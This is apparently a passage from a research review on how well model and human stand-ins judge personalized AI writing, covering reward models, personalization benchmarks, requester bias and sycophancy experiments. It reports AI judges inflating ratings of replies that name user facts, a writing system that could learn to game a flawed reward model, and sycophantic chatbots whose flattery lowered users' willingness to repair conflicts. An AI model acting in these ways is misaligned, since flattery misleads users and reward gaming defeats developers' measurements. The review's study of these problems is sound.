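The readers in *LiteraryTaste* and the annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* judged texts that nobody had written for them. Participants in PRISM, the dataset from which Dong and colleagues took their chatbot replies, were closer to the position of someone requesting a text, because they wrote their own messages and rated several models' replies from 1 to 100. They also gave demographic details, described themselves, and said what they wanted from an AI system. The dataset contains more than 8,000 conversations with about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Many of the conversations are about values or controversial subjects, so they differ from a request for a speech or story.

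Another source is Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a message to two unnamed models and choose the better reply. The data include no demographic details, but some visitors voted often enough to leave a record of their past choices.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned the Arena and PRISM datasets into a hard test of personalization. They kept users with at least five recorded choices and used a language model to select requests whose best answer was likely to depend on the person. They then kept only pairs of replies on which five model judges strongly disagreed, which left 131 Arena and 723 PRISM users. Because this removes pairs where one reply is clearly better, a judge with no profile of the user does only a little better than chance.

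Three systems have used this test or versions of it. Each is meant to be a reward model or to help one. A reward model scores texts so that a developer can train another model to earn higher scores.

- SynthesizeMe has a language model guess why a user made each past choice and keeps the explanations that lead to correct predictions. From these it writes a profile, and it then adds the past choices that are most useful as examples.
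- P-GenRM, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trains a model to infer what a user probably wants in the current situation, write weighted criteria, and score each reply against them. The same user might want short answers while driving and livelier ones in a casual chat.
- EpiPersona, from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, compresses past choices into a small set of codes that many users share. It combines a user's codes with the new request to write a description of what the user wants, which a separate judge then reads.

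The table compares each system with a judge that was given the same tests but no profile. For SynthesizeMe, the table uses the version that did best on each dataset.

| System | Arena, no profile | Arena, with profile | Gain | PRISM, no profile | PRISM, with profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | 56.7% | 62.0% | 5.3 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 3.4 |
| P-GenRM | 56.4% | 72.7% | 16.3 | 52.0% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
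| EpiPersona | 64.4% | 66.1% | 1.7 | 56.3% | 59.4% | 3.1 |

P-GenRM's gains look far larger because its judge was specially trained on these datasets and the judge it is compared with was not. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on many users' choices, without data on who made each choice. It reached 67.2% on Arena and 63.3% on PRISM, so P-GenRM's gains over it are only 5.5 and 2.1 points.

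Ryan and colleagues found the same pattern. Their largest ordinary reward model scored 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above any of their prompt-based judges. Adding SynthesizeMe profiles raised these scores by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. When a developer has thousands of choices from similar users, learning what those users generally like can help more than learning about one of them.

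The gains from prompting alone are also uncertain. Ryan and colleagues' Arena results have a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction. In the EpiPersona tests, SynthesizeMe gained only 1 to 2 points on PRISM and at most about half a point on Arena. EpiPersona's gain on Arena was within the margin of error.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also simulated a matched panel by having their model score the replies from the viewpoints of eight users with similar preferences and averaging the results. Accuracy was 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, compared with 73.6% and 65.8% when the model scored the replies eight times using the user's own history. Combining sixteen scores based on the user's own history with eight from the viewpoints of similar users worked best, at 75.9% and 68.1%, but increasing the number of similar users to sixteen lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%. No similar user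 read the replies, so a real matched panel might do better or worse.

Past choices help less when a new request is unlike the user's earlier ones, which is a problem for rare requests such as a wedding speech. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy was about 4 points lower on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones for EpiPersona, and 14 to 18 points lower for SynthesizeMe and another earlier method.

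### Stories written for one reader

All the tests so far ask the stand-in to predict a verdict on an existing text. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) instead uses a stand-in to help write stories that a particular person will like. A language model infers the person's tastes from past ratings or choices, then takes on that person's role. It writes three to five criteria for a good story, criticizes a draft, and suggests changes. The writing model revises the story, and the cycle can repeat up to seven times.

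Fourteen graduate students tested the results. Each first rated some stories and commented on the ratings, which gave the system information about their taste. They then read three stories based on the same premise, each from a different method, and rated on a ten-point scale how well each story matched their own preferences. Each student did this for four premises, producing 168 ratings in all.

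Agreement between raters can't be calculated in this design because no two students rated the same set of personalized stories. If the researchers had shown one student's stories to the others, low agreement could have meant that the personalization had worked. Each student compared the methods directly, so the test doesn't depend on students agreeing or using the scale in the same way.

A researcher could check a stand-in by having it rate each story on the student's behalf, then correlating its ratings with the student's own. With twelve stories per student, the estimate for any one student would be very rough, but the average over all fourteen would be more useful.

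Ueda and Takayanagi also ran a much larger automated evaluation with two existing datasets, one of people's choices between story plots and the other of film reviews and ratings. For the plots, they used PerSE, a judge that other researchers had built to predict a person's story preferences from their history. It picked PREFINE's stories over unpersonalized ones in 98% of the comparisons where its choice did not depend on which story came first. For the film data, GPT-4o gave PREFINE's stories an average of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the unpersonalized ones.

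The researchers report that both the human and automated evaluations favored PREFINE. But the 98% is much weaker evidence than the students' ratings of whether people would like the stories, because the people in the plot dataset never read the new stories and PerSE had only one past choice from each of them. PREFINE worked from that same choice, so a story could score well by fitting a guess about the person even if the guess was wrong.

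### Which information helps most

No study has compared demographics, self-descriptions, past choices and stated reasons on the same people. In the closest test, which was small, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different information about PRISM users and had it predict their preferences on 15% of the data.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
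| Demographics | 63.3% |
| How much the user values qualities such as fluency and factuality | 63.6% |
| Profile inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Instructions for how an AI system should reply | 64.2% |
| The last three together | 66.2% |

Single kinds of information differ by at most one point, so their order could easily change in another sample. Still, it makes sense that instructions such as "be kind and respectful" would help more than a general self-description. The instructions concern the replies themselves, while a judge who is told that someone values honesty still has to work out which reply that person would prefer.

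The evidence that past choices help more than demographics is stronger. In another test with PRISM, the same researchers gave two sizes of the Llama model either a user's demographics or examples of the user's past choices. Demographics raised accuracy by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, while past choices raised it by 4.2 and 3.1 points. Ryan and colleagues also found that past choices were more useful than demographics with their largest model, and that demographics slightly lowered its accuracy on PRISM.

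Demographics helped more in the tests by Dong and colleagues. A full profile raised accuracy by 6 points on the survey questions and by about 4 on the less heavily filtered PRISM replies. But a very thin profile may be worse than none. Given only a PRISM participant's level of education, GPT-4 was about 60% accurate, compared with 68.5% for a judge with no profile. It may have given an irrelevant fact too much weight.

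How a system presents past choices also matters. With Ryan and colleagues' largest model, a written profile alone did no better than no profile, and the improvement came from including examples of the user's actual choices. A summary such as "prefers clear, structured answers" fits many people and can leave out what distinguishes one user from another. On Arena, each additional past choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, over a range of 2 to 15 choices.

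Stand-ins seem to predict a person's choices better when they see the person's reasons as well as past choices, although the evidence comes from one group of professional annotators judging chatbot replies. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, adding reasons to the past choices raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. Each explanation took about five minutes and each choice under a minute, so eight explained examples would take a requester around 45 minutes.

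A record of the person's past choices is therefore probably the best single source, with reasons if the person is willing to give them. The improvement is still small. On the filtered PRISM pairs, past choices typically bring a gain from 54% to 57%, which raises κ only from 0.08 to 0.14.

Reasons might help a stand-in more if they were about the text being judged. A requester who rejects the first draft of her speech could explain that the joke about the former fiancé would hurt her sister, which a stand-in could not learn from her choices among other texts. None of these studies tested whether a stand-in that knew why she had rejected one draft could predict her verdict on the next.

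## Personalization benchmarks that leave the user out

Most benchmarks for personalized writing can't account for a requester's reasons or choices, because nobody asks her about them. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets developers compare systems without running a new user study each time. The tests in the previous section scored stand-ins against the person's own verdict, whereas these benchmarks substitute something else for that verdict and treat it as correct.

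LongLaMP, a benchmark for long personalized texts, compares the generated text with something the user once wrote. PersonalLLM uses simulated users built from reward models. PrefEval, CUPID and PersonaLens use invented users with preset preferences. Other benchmarks rely on outsiders who are given information about the user.

| Substitute for the user's verdict | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
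|---|---|---|
| Text the person once wrote | The new text resembles the old one | Whether the person would like it |
| Simulated users built from reward models | The system adapts to differences among those models | Whether people differ in the same ways |
| Invented profiles | The system follows preferences that someone wrote down | Whether it could serve a person whose preferences are unstated or inconsistent |
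| Outside annotators | The text seems suitable to people who have read about the user | Whether the user agrees |

### Text the person once wrote

Suppose the requester gave a speech at a friend's wedding last year. A developer could hide that speech from an AI system, describe the occasion, and score the system by how closely its speech resembles hers. The LongLaMP benchmark works roughly like this. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, note that it measures resemblance with ROUGE and METEOR, which mainly count shared words and phrases. ExPerT, a newer scoring method, uses a language model to compare the two texts instead.

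The old speech is evidence of how she writes, but she may have disliked it, which could be why she is asking for help now. She might also be happy with many different speeches, but a speech scores well on the benchmark only if it resembles the old one.

Similarity in style is also hard to measure. Jangra and colleagues tested several measures on 636 comparisons, using material that included short stories, song lyrics and emails. In each comparison, they checked which of two texts a measure rated as closer in style to a sample of an author's writing. In the easiest version, one text was by the same author and the other was a different kind of text by someone else. In a harder version, both texts were of the same kind. In the hardest, GPT-4o wrote both texts for the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

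| Measure | Different author, different kind of text | Different author, same kind of text | AI text with or without a writing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared phrases | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance, a model trained to compare styles | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |

The last column is the closest to choosing between two AI drafts of a speech. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU there could be due to chance, and even the best combination of measures reached only about 70%. Some of the errors may have occurred because GPT-4o failed to pick up the author's style from the sample.

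### Preferences set by the designers

Simulated users can judge any number of drafts with little effort. But PersonalLLM's simulated users can differ only where the reward models behind them differ. If none of those models' scores depend on whether the canoe story is true, no combination of those scores will either.

When designers invent a user's profile, they know which reply is supposed to be right. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test model judges. It contains 403 scenarios built from synthetic conversations, each with one suitable reply and one containing a deliberate error. The judge has to decide whether a reply uses the user's history correctly, too little or too much. In one scenario, a user first insists on online-only options and later says that a mix of online and in-person is better, so a reply that still offers only online options relies on an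 outdated preference.

Two human annotators judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models.

| Judge | Caught replies that used too little | Caught replies that used too much | Wrongly faulted suitable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, on average | 94% | 56% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 70% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 60% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 53% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 33% | 1% |

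The annotators almost always noticed when a reply ignored something the user had asked for. They were much worse at noticing when a reply used information irrelevant to the request or assumed something about the user that the history didn't support. Two models did better on those replies, although Kimi K2.5 also faulted a quarter of the suitable replies. The researchers grouped outdated preferences, as in the online-only example, with preferences given the wrong weight in a separate category. The annotators caught 81% of these errors on average, and the four models caught between 29% and 71%.

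When a reply ignored a preference, the models often noticed a problem but misidentified it. Across the whole benchmark, they said 27% of such replies used too much of the user's history. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so finding the information was not the main difficulty.

Model judges picked the suitable reply in 89% of pairs when they saw both replies side by side. When they scored each reply separately, they gave the suitable one the higher score in only 63% of pairs. So testing a judge on pairs doesn't show that it can tell whether a single reply suits the user.

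The designers set the standard for what counts as an error in all these cases. To check that standard, Liu and colleagues had annotators decide independently how much each preference should influence the reply, and the annotators agreed with the designers in 86% of cases. A real requester could still judge the reply differently, for example by asking for a short speech and then loving a long one.

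In other benchmarks, the reply meant to suit the user might win simply because it is better written. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had five annotators check the general quality of pairs of replies to 2,830 requests, and regenerated the faulty ones. The first round found problems in only 156 pairs. The paper concludes that the replies in each pair differ mainly in how well they meet the user's needs. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of whether a judge can apply a profile, but the user might still prefer the reply that the benchmark treats as the worse match.

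### Real users and outside judges

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues used real conversations instead of invented ones. They took them from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and grouped them by internet address to approximate individual users. Their dataset covers 50 users and 550 conversations. Three annotators from Prolific, none of whom was one of the users, judged material from 47 of the users.

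A model listed facts about each user, and the annotators decided whether the conversations supported them. They did the same for 30 invented users from PrefEval, CUPID and PersonaLens. With real conversations, the annotators found an additional 22% of the facts doubtful or wrong. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. Others mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter. A benchmark that supplies a ready-made profile skips the step of inferring facts from conversations, so it can make personalization look easier than it is.

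The researchers then paired the facts with 41 requests from a separate collection. Annotators and five models decided whether each fact should affect the answer.

| Judges compared | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.60 |
| Two annotators | 0.43 |
| A model and an annotator | 0.30 |

The models' judgments agreed with one another more than with people's, and more than people's judgments agreed among themselves. The models also marked 40% to 60% of facts as relevant, compared with about 20% for each annotator. One small model, Qwen3-4B, rated a user's creativity as something that should affect the answer to a basic question about music theory.

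This difference in numbers limits how high κ can be. Suppose an annotator marks 20% of the facts as relevant and a model marks 50%, including every fact the annotator marked. They agree on 70% of the facts and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is only 0.4. The models' κ of 0.30 could therefore mean that they recognize most of the relevant facts but also mark many irrelevant ones.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told judges to answer yes if a fact would change the reply in any way. The models may have taken that more literally than the annotators did. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the annotators' decisions, the share of its selections that matched the annotators' majority rose from 27% to 61%.

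The annotators' agreement with one another may be slightly overstated. After a pilot with seven people, the researchers dropped two whose answers were far from the others', then chose three who agreed moderately well. The annotation screen also showed the models' votes, which could have swayed the annotators toward the models' choices and made the gap look smaller.

### Personalized replies that were no better

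In the last part of the study, the five models wrote replies with and without the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared the two versions without knowing which was which. For each fact, they gave a rating that the researchers converted to a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic reply) to 5 (strong preference for the personalized one).

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized replies equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was slightly above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Personalization therefore did little on average, even when the models received facts that people had already judged relevant.

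The same models also acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model rated personalization more favorably than the annotators did. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest correlation and the most inflated ratings. Its ratings could help a developer rank replies, but they would badly mislead one deciding whether to personalize at all.

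The correlation of 0.38 is less poor than it looks, because the annotators didn't agree closely with one another either. Their weighted κ, which penalizes small differences in rating less than large ones, was 0.31, and their ratings correlated at 0.33. By the earlier formula for panels, the ratings of a fourth annotator who agreed with the three as much as they agreed with one another would correlate at about 0.44 with their average. The best models come fairly close to that, so their inflated ratings are stronger evidence against them than their low correlations.

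Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the inflation to replies that mention a fact about the user but are otherwise unchanged. Such a reply might open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue like the generic one. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to replies that mentioned facts explicitly, while the annotators showed almost no preference. The more often a model mentioned facts explicitly in its own replies, the more it favored such replies as a judge, although this pattern comes from only five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely mentioned facts explicitly, and it penalized explicit mentions much more than the annotators did.

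The researchers also trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models reached a correlation of only about 0.3. This is probably in part because the annotators disagreed with one another, so their ratings gave the models no consistent standard to learn.

Because the annotators weren't the users, the study shows a gap between models and outsiders, not between models and users. The users hadn't written the 41 requests either. A user might have valued a reply that left the annotators indifferent, or found it more intrusive than they did. The researchers acknowledge that the user would ideally be the judge. In *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a Language Interaction Lab blog post about the study, they write that knowing what makes a response better for someone "probably requires asking you".

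### Annotators who can't tell the difference

Outsiders sometimes struggle to see any difference between a personalized text and a generic one. Jangra and colleagues had three annotators compare 396 pairs of texts written by GPT-4o, which was given a sample of an author's writing for only one text in each pair. The annotators judged which text better covered the request, which was closer to the author's style, and which they would use if they had to write the response themselves. The most common answer to all three questions was "both". They picked one text over the other in only 91 of the 396 pairs for coverage, 35 for style and 43 for which they would use.

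The annotators gave the same answer 78% of the time on content, 64% on style and 40% on usefulness. A month later, they judged 129 of the pairs again, with similar results (74%, 62% and 39%). These figures are not corrected for chance, and because "both" was such a common answer, the 64% agreement on style could be little better than guessing.

Annotators answered the question about usefulness by judging what they would use themselves, not what the author would use. Some disagreement is therefore expected, because people who write differently need different starting points. A benchmark that treated the majority's answer as correct would measure the annotators' taste.

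The researchers also compared automatic measures with the annotators' decisive choices. The best α was about 0.10, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.08. These estimates are rough because there were so few decisive choices, but they give no reason to think that a model can settle the cases people find difficult.

The annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* had similar trouble. The paper studies "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge informally how well it suits them. Of 51 mostly technical AI users surveyed, 82% had done this. In the researchers' automated version, a model rewrites standard programming tasks to suit a described user, and model judges compare the answers from that user's point of view.

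Personalizing the tasks could reverse the result. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original tasks but on 77% of the personalized ones. Rewording the tasks without personalizing them made little difference, so new wording alone didn't explain the reversal.

Six graduate students checked a sample of the comparisons. On the original tasks, their average κ with one another was 0.80. On the personalized tasks it was −0.17, slightly worse than chance, while the model judges agreed with one another perfectly. The sample contained only eight personalized comparisons, and the researchers had selected cases where at least two model judges agreed, so the models' agreement means little. The researchers call the human results on personalized tasks inconclusive, so the reversal rests on the model judges alone.

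### Tasks that outsiders find easier

Other studies report much better agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and chose which of two replies was more personalized and useful. Across 419 judgments, a model judge matched the students' majority choice 90% of the time (κ = 0.80).

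The question may explain much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. A reader can often see that a reply is more personalized, because it refers to the profile or adapts to it openly, but it is harder to judge whether that makes the reply better. The replies also came from two small models before and after extra training, and some of the pairs may have differed greatly in quality.

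*OP-Bench* (2026) made the task easier still by showing annotators the user's profile and memories with the relevant ones highlighted. Twelve annotators chose which of two replies was more over-personalized, taking about a minute per request. Highlighting probably saves time and makes the judgments more consistent. It also spares annotators from deciding which facts matter, a question on which Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately.

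The best result for outsiders comes from *UXBench Pro*. It includes 800 pairs of replies from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and, unlike most benchmarks, records which reply the user preferred, as shown by their own behavior.

| Judge | Matched the user's choice |
|---|---|
| Ten contracted annotators, on average | 83% |
| Model trained on users' preferences, with a profile | 82% |
| The same model without a profile | 77% |
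| General-purpose models without a profile | 55–65% |

This suggests that outsiders can often tell which reply a user preferred. But people had verified the pairs, and the designers had sorted them by the reason the preferred reply was better, such as that it recognized what the user needed. Outsiders will find such pairs easier to judge than pairs where the user simply liked one reply more. The annotators' 83% therefore probably overestimates how well outsiders would choose between two competent wedding speeches.

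The profiles gave only broad categories, such as age group, education and how heavily the person used AI. Adding a profile raised the models' accuracy by about 11 points on average on pairs where the better reply was the one that matched the user's preferred style. It made almost no difference on pairs that depended on recognizing the user's situation or underlying need, probably because the conversation itself contained most of what a judge needed.

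Judges can also agree because they lack the same information. In *PersonaCUABench*, only the simulated user rated results against the full statement of its needs. The two annotators agreed more with an outside model judge (κ = 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failures. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the annotators would have picked the less accurate one.

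### From a better judge to better text

A reward model that judges pairs of texts more accurately isn't necessarily better for training a writing system or choosing among its drafts. *UXBench Pro* cites earlier research across 49 kinds of real-world task, which found that reward models' accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with how useful they were for improving a system's output.

An accuracy test covers a fixed set of texts, while a writing system in training produces new ones and is trained to raise their scores. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 80% of the requester's choices but overrates any speech that mentions her sister by name. If few of the test speeches overuse the name, the flaw hardly affects the model's accuracy. A writing system trained on its scores could still learn to put the sister's name in every sentence. A reward model that was right only 75% of the time,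 but whose errors followed no pattern, might lead to better speeches.

The judges that gave higher scores to replies explicitly mentioning user facts have this kind of flaw. A developer who trained a system on those scores would probably get more replies that begin by reminding users of their hobbies.

Accuracy on pairs can also mislead a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of many drafts. If most test pairs contain one clearly weaker text, the model can score well by rejecting it. Choosing among the ten best drafts of a speech depends on smaller differences, which the test may barely have measured.

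An average score can also hide people with unusual preferences. *UXBench Pro* had seven assistants write replies with and without a user's profile, and a model judge compared them. The judge preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Scrambling the profile removed more than half of this drop, so the judge was responding partly to the match between the reply and the particular user.

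Even with the correct profile, the judge preferred personalized replies in only 45% of comparisons overall. The figure varied with how people usually gave feedback:

| User's usual feedback | Judge preferred the personalized reply |
|---|---|
| Frequent and mixed | 63% |
| Mostly negative | 61% |
| Mostly positive | 44% |
| None | 40% |
| Occasional | 38% |

These are a model's verdicts, and the users never saw the replies. But if the verdicts are roughly right, a developer who looked only at the overall figure would switch personalization off for everyone, including the critical users it seemed to help. People who gave little or no feedback made up about two-thirds of the users, so they dominated the average. When the researchers gave each group equal weight, personalized and generic replies came out almost exactly even. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose personalized replies did better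 in all five groups, although it ranked sixth of the seven on general quality.

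## Experiments on the requester's bias and whether outsiders correct it

The requester's own verdict contains noise and may also be biased. Researchers have measured both, though rarely in the same people.

### How often people repeat their own choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. A model answered each query twice, once with stored facts about the person and once without, and the person chose the reply they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

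| First preference | Same choice three days later | Highest accuracy a stand-in could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59–71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 (74%) | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 68–80% |

The last column follows from the repeat rates. Suppose that on each occasion a person picks the reply she lastingly prefers with probability *q*. She makes the same choice twice if she picks that reply both times or the other one both times, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This repeat rate is 0.68 when *q* is 0.8, so a stand-in that always picked the reply she lastingly prefers would match 80% of her choices.

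The limit is lower if her uncertainty is concentrated in some of the pairs. If she is certain about 36% of them and chooses at random on the rest, she still repeats 68% of her choices (36% plus half of 64%), but a perfect stand-in would match only 68% of her choices. The true limit is probably in between.

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate is about 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Anyone who answered "about the same" the second time would have counted as changing their choice, so there may have been fewer full reversals than the table suggests. But the researchers selected pairs in which the stored facts made a substantial difference, so a requester choosing between two similar drafts of a speech might be less consistent.

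The paper also reports on a model trained to predict people's choices. It was right on 72.8% of pairs with a strong preference, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% at which people agreed with themselves. But a stand-in could be more accurate than people's self-agreement rate, so there could be up to 12 points left to gain. General-purpose judges were right on only 58% to 60% of the same pairs, while always choosing the reply without stored facts would have been right on 55%.

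Two of the automated judges also overvalued personalization. People preferred the reply that used their stored facts in 45% of these pairs, while the two judges chose it in 67% and 81%. Zhang, Liu and August had found a similar bias when they compared models with outside annotators, whereas this study compared the judges with the people whose facts the replies used.

A panel is not necessarily a better choice than a noisy requester. Under the earlier rating model, someone who repeats 68% of her choices gives ratings that correlate at about 0.54 from one occasion to the next. A single rating then correlates at 0.73 with her lasting taste, and the average of two ratings from different days at 0.84. A very large random panel would beat her single rating only if two random readers agreed on more than about 59% of pairs. The lay readers in the two studies of literary passages agreed on about 55%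 and 57%. This comparison mixes chatbot replies with fiction, but it is a reason to ask the requester again before hiring strangers. Asking again would reduce the noise in her ratings but not the bias.

### Replies that take the requester's side

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic replies affect people in a conflict. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or disapproved of them. In a third experiment, 800 people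 discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming replies, compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
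| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The closest measure of how they would behave was a letter they wrote to the other person in the conflict. People who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault in 75% of their letters, compared with 50% for people who had received affirming replies.

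Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI system, but it influenced them as much as one they believed a person had written. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like also made no detectable difference to their judgments of the conflict. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as objective or fair.

The participants who imagined a conflict had no quarrel of their own and were taking someone else's point of view, much as an informed outsider would. They still preferred the affirming replies, by at least as much as the people discussing real conflicts, though the experiments used different conflicts and formats, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Outsiders whom a developer asks to put themselves in the requester's place may therefore adopt her bias too.

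It is less clear that the affirming replies harmed people. The researchers heard only one side of each real conflict, so they couldn't know when an apology was the right response. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval.

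Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, make the related criticism that the experiments did not include people who decided without AI. Their own experiment, which did, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to a more sycophantic one, or have no conversation.

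The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. It still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. In an accompanying survey, 82% of 249 experts had expected AI to push such people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction compared with no conversation, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

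Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found no benefit from extra flattery. About 400 people used one of four versions of the same model to discuss a policy question or get feedback on emails they were writing, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors. The versions were an ordinary one, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The final emails also showed no significant difference in quality when graded by a model that was not told which version had been used.

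These results are consistent with each other if people mark down criticism more than they reward extra praise. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, whereas the other two teams compared extra affirmation with the amount an ordinary chatbot gives. If this explanation is right, the requester could probably choose fairly between two supportive replies to her message about the quarrel. She would be a worse judge of the reply that mentions her two days' notice, because her rating would partly reflect how she felt reading it.

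In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices getting chatbot help with a technical problem, one participant had a mistaken theory about why a machine-learning model was failing. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected it, but the participant ignored the advice, still believed the theory afterward, and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Other participants reacted differently. One distrusted a chatbot that kept agreeing and said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

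### Pride in the result

People tend to overvalue things they helped make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. This effect could inflate a requester's rating of a speech she planned and an AI system wrote.

The clearest measurement of the requester's bias comes from a study of pictures, *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024). Participants wrote instructions for an image generator, made as many images as they liked, and entered one in an online exhibition. They scored their own image 1.7 to 2.0 points higher on an 11-point scale than outside evaluators did.

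Two things besides pride may also explain part of the gap. The ten images with the highest scores each won $25, so creators had a reason to rate their own images highly. They also chose the image they liked best from everything they had made. A person who picks an image by her own taste should like it more than strangers do, even if she takes no pride in it.

The same problem arises with any personalized text. If the requester gives her speech a 9 and a lay panel gives it a 6, she may have scored it higher because she is proud of it or because the system wrote something that suits her. A researcher could try to separate these explanations by having people judge texts without knowing which one came from their own instructions. That might work for a poem about autumn, but the requester would recognize her speech at once from details such as the canoe.

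Creators don't always overrate work they helped make. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), researchers gave the papers they had produced with AI agents an average of 4.13 out of 10, while outside researchers gave the same papers 4.38. But the outsiders scored the papers 0.25 points lower on clarity, perhaps because the creators already knew what the papers meant. The requester could likewise fail to notice that a speech leaves out who was in the canoe.

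People may also lose track of what they contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people produce ideas and texts with and without AI. A week later, participants often misremembered which ones had involved AI and were overconfident in their answers. Someone could sincerely take credit for a line that a chatbot wrote, and a delay before judging might strengthen their pride in it instead of letting it fade.

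### How a text comes across

People don't always prefer their own writing to an AI's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. An AI system then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their view better.

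About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped with. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer, but they also rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them sound more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI could do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI version or preferred it to their own.

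Outsiders are the right judges of this question because it is about how readers react. A panel could similarly tell the requester that her speech makes her sound smug, which she may not be able to hear herself. But wedding guests who have known her for years might react differently from strangers.

The readers' reactions can't show which paragraph represented the writer more accurately. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion as a change from how people came across in their own words, but some people sound less sure in writing than they are. The AI version changed perceived confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed the least confident. Those writers may have felt that it finally said what they meant.

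To correct the distortion, the researchers used readers' ratings to train reward models, which then picked drafts that misrepresented writers' views less. But writers were less willing to accept these drafts. An outsider's correction can therefore make a text represent the requester more accurately while making her like it less.

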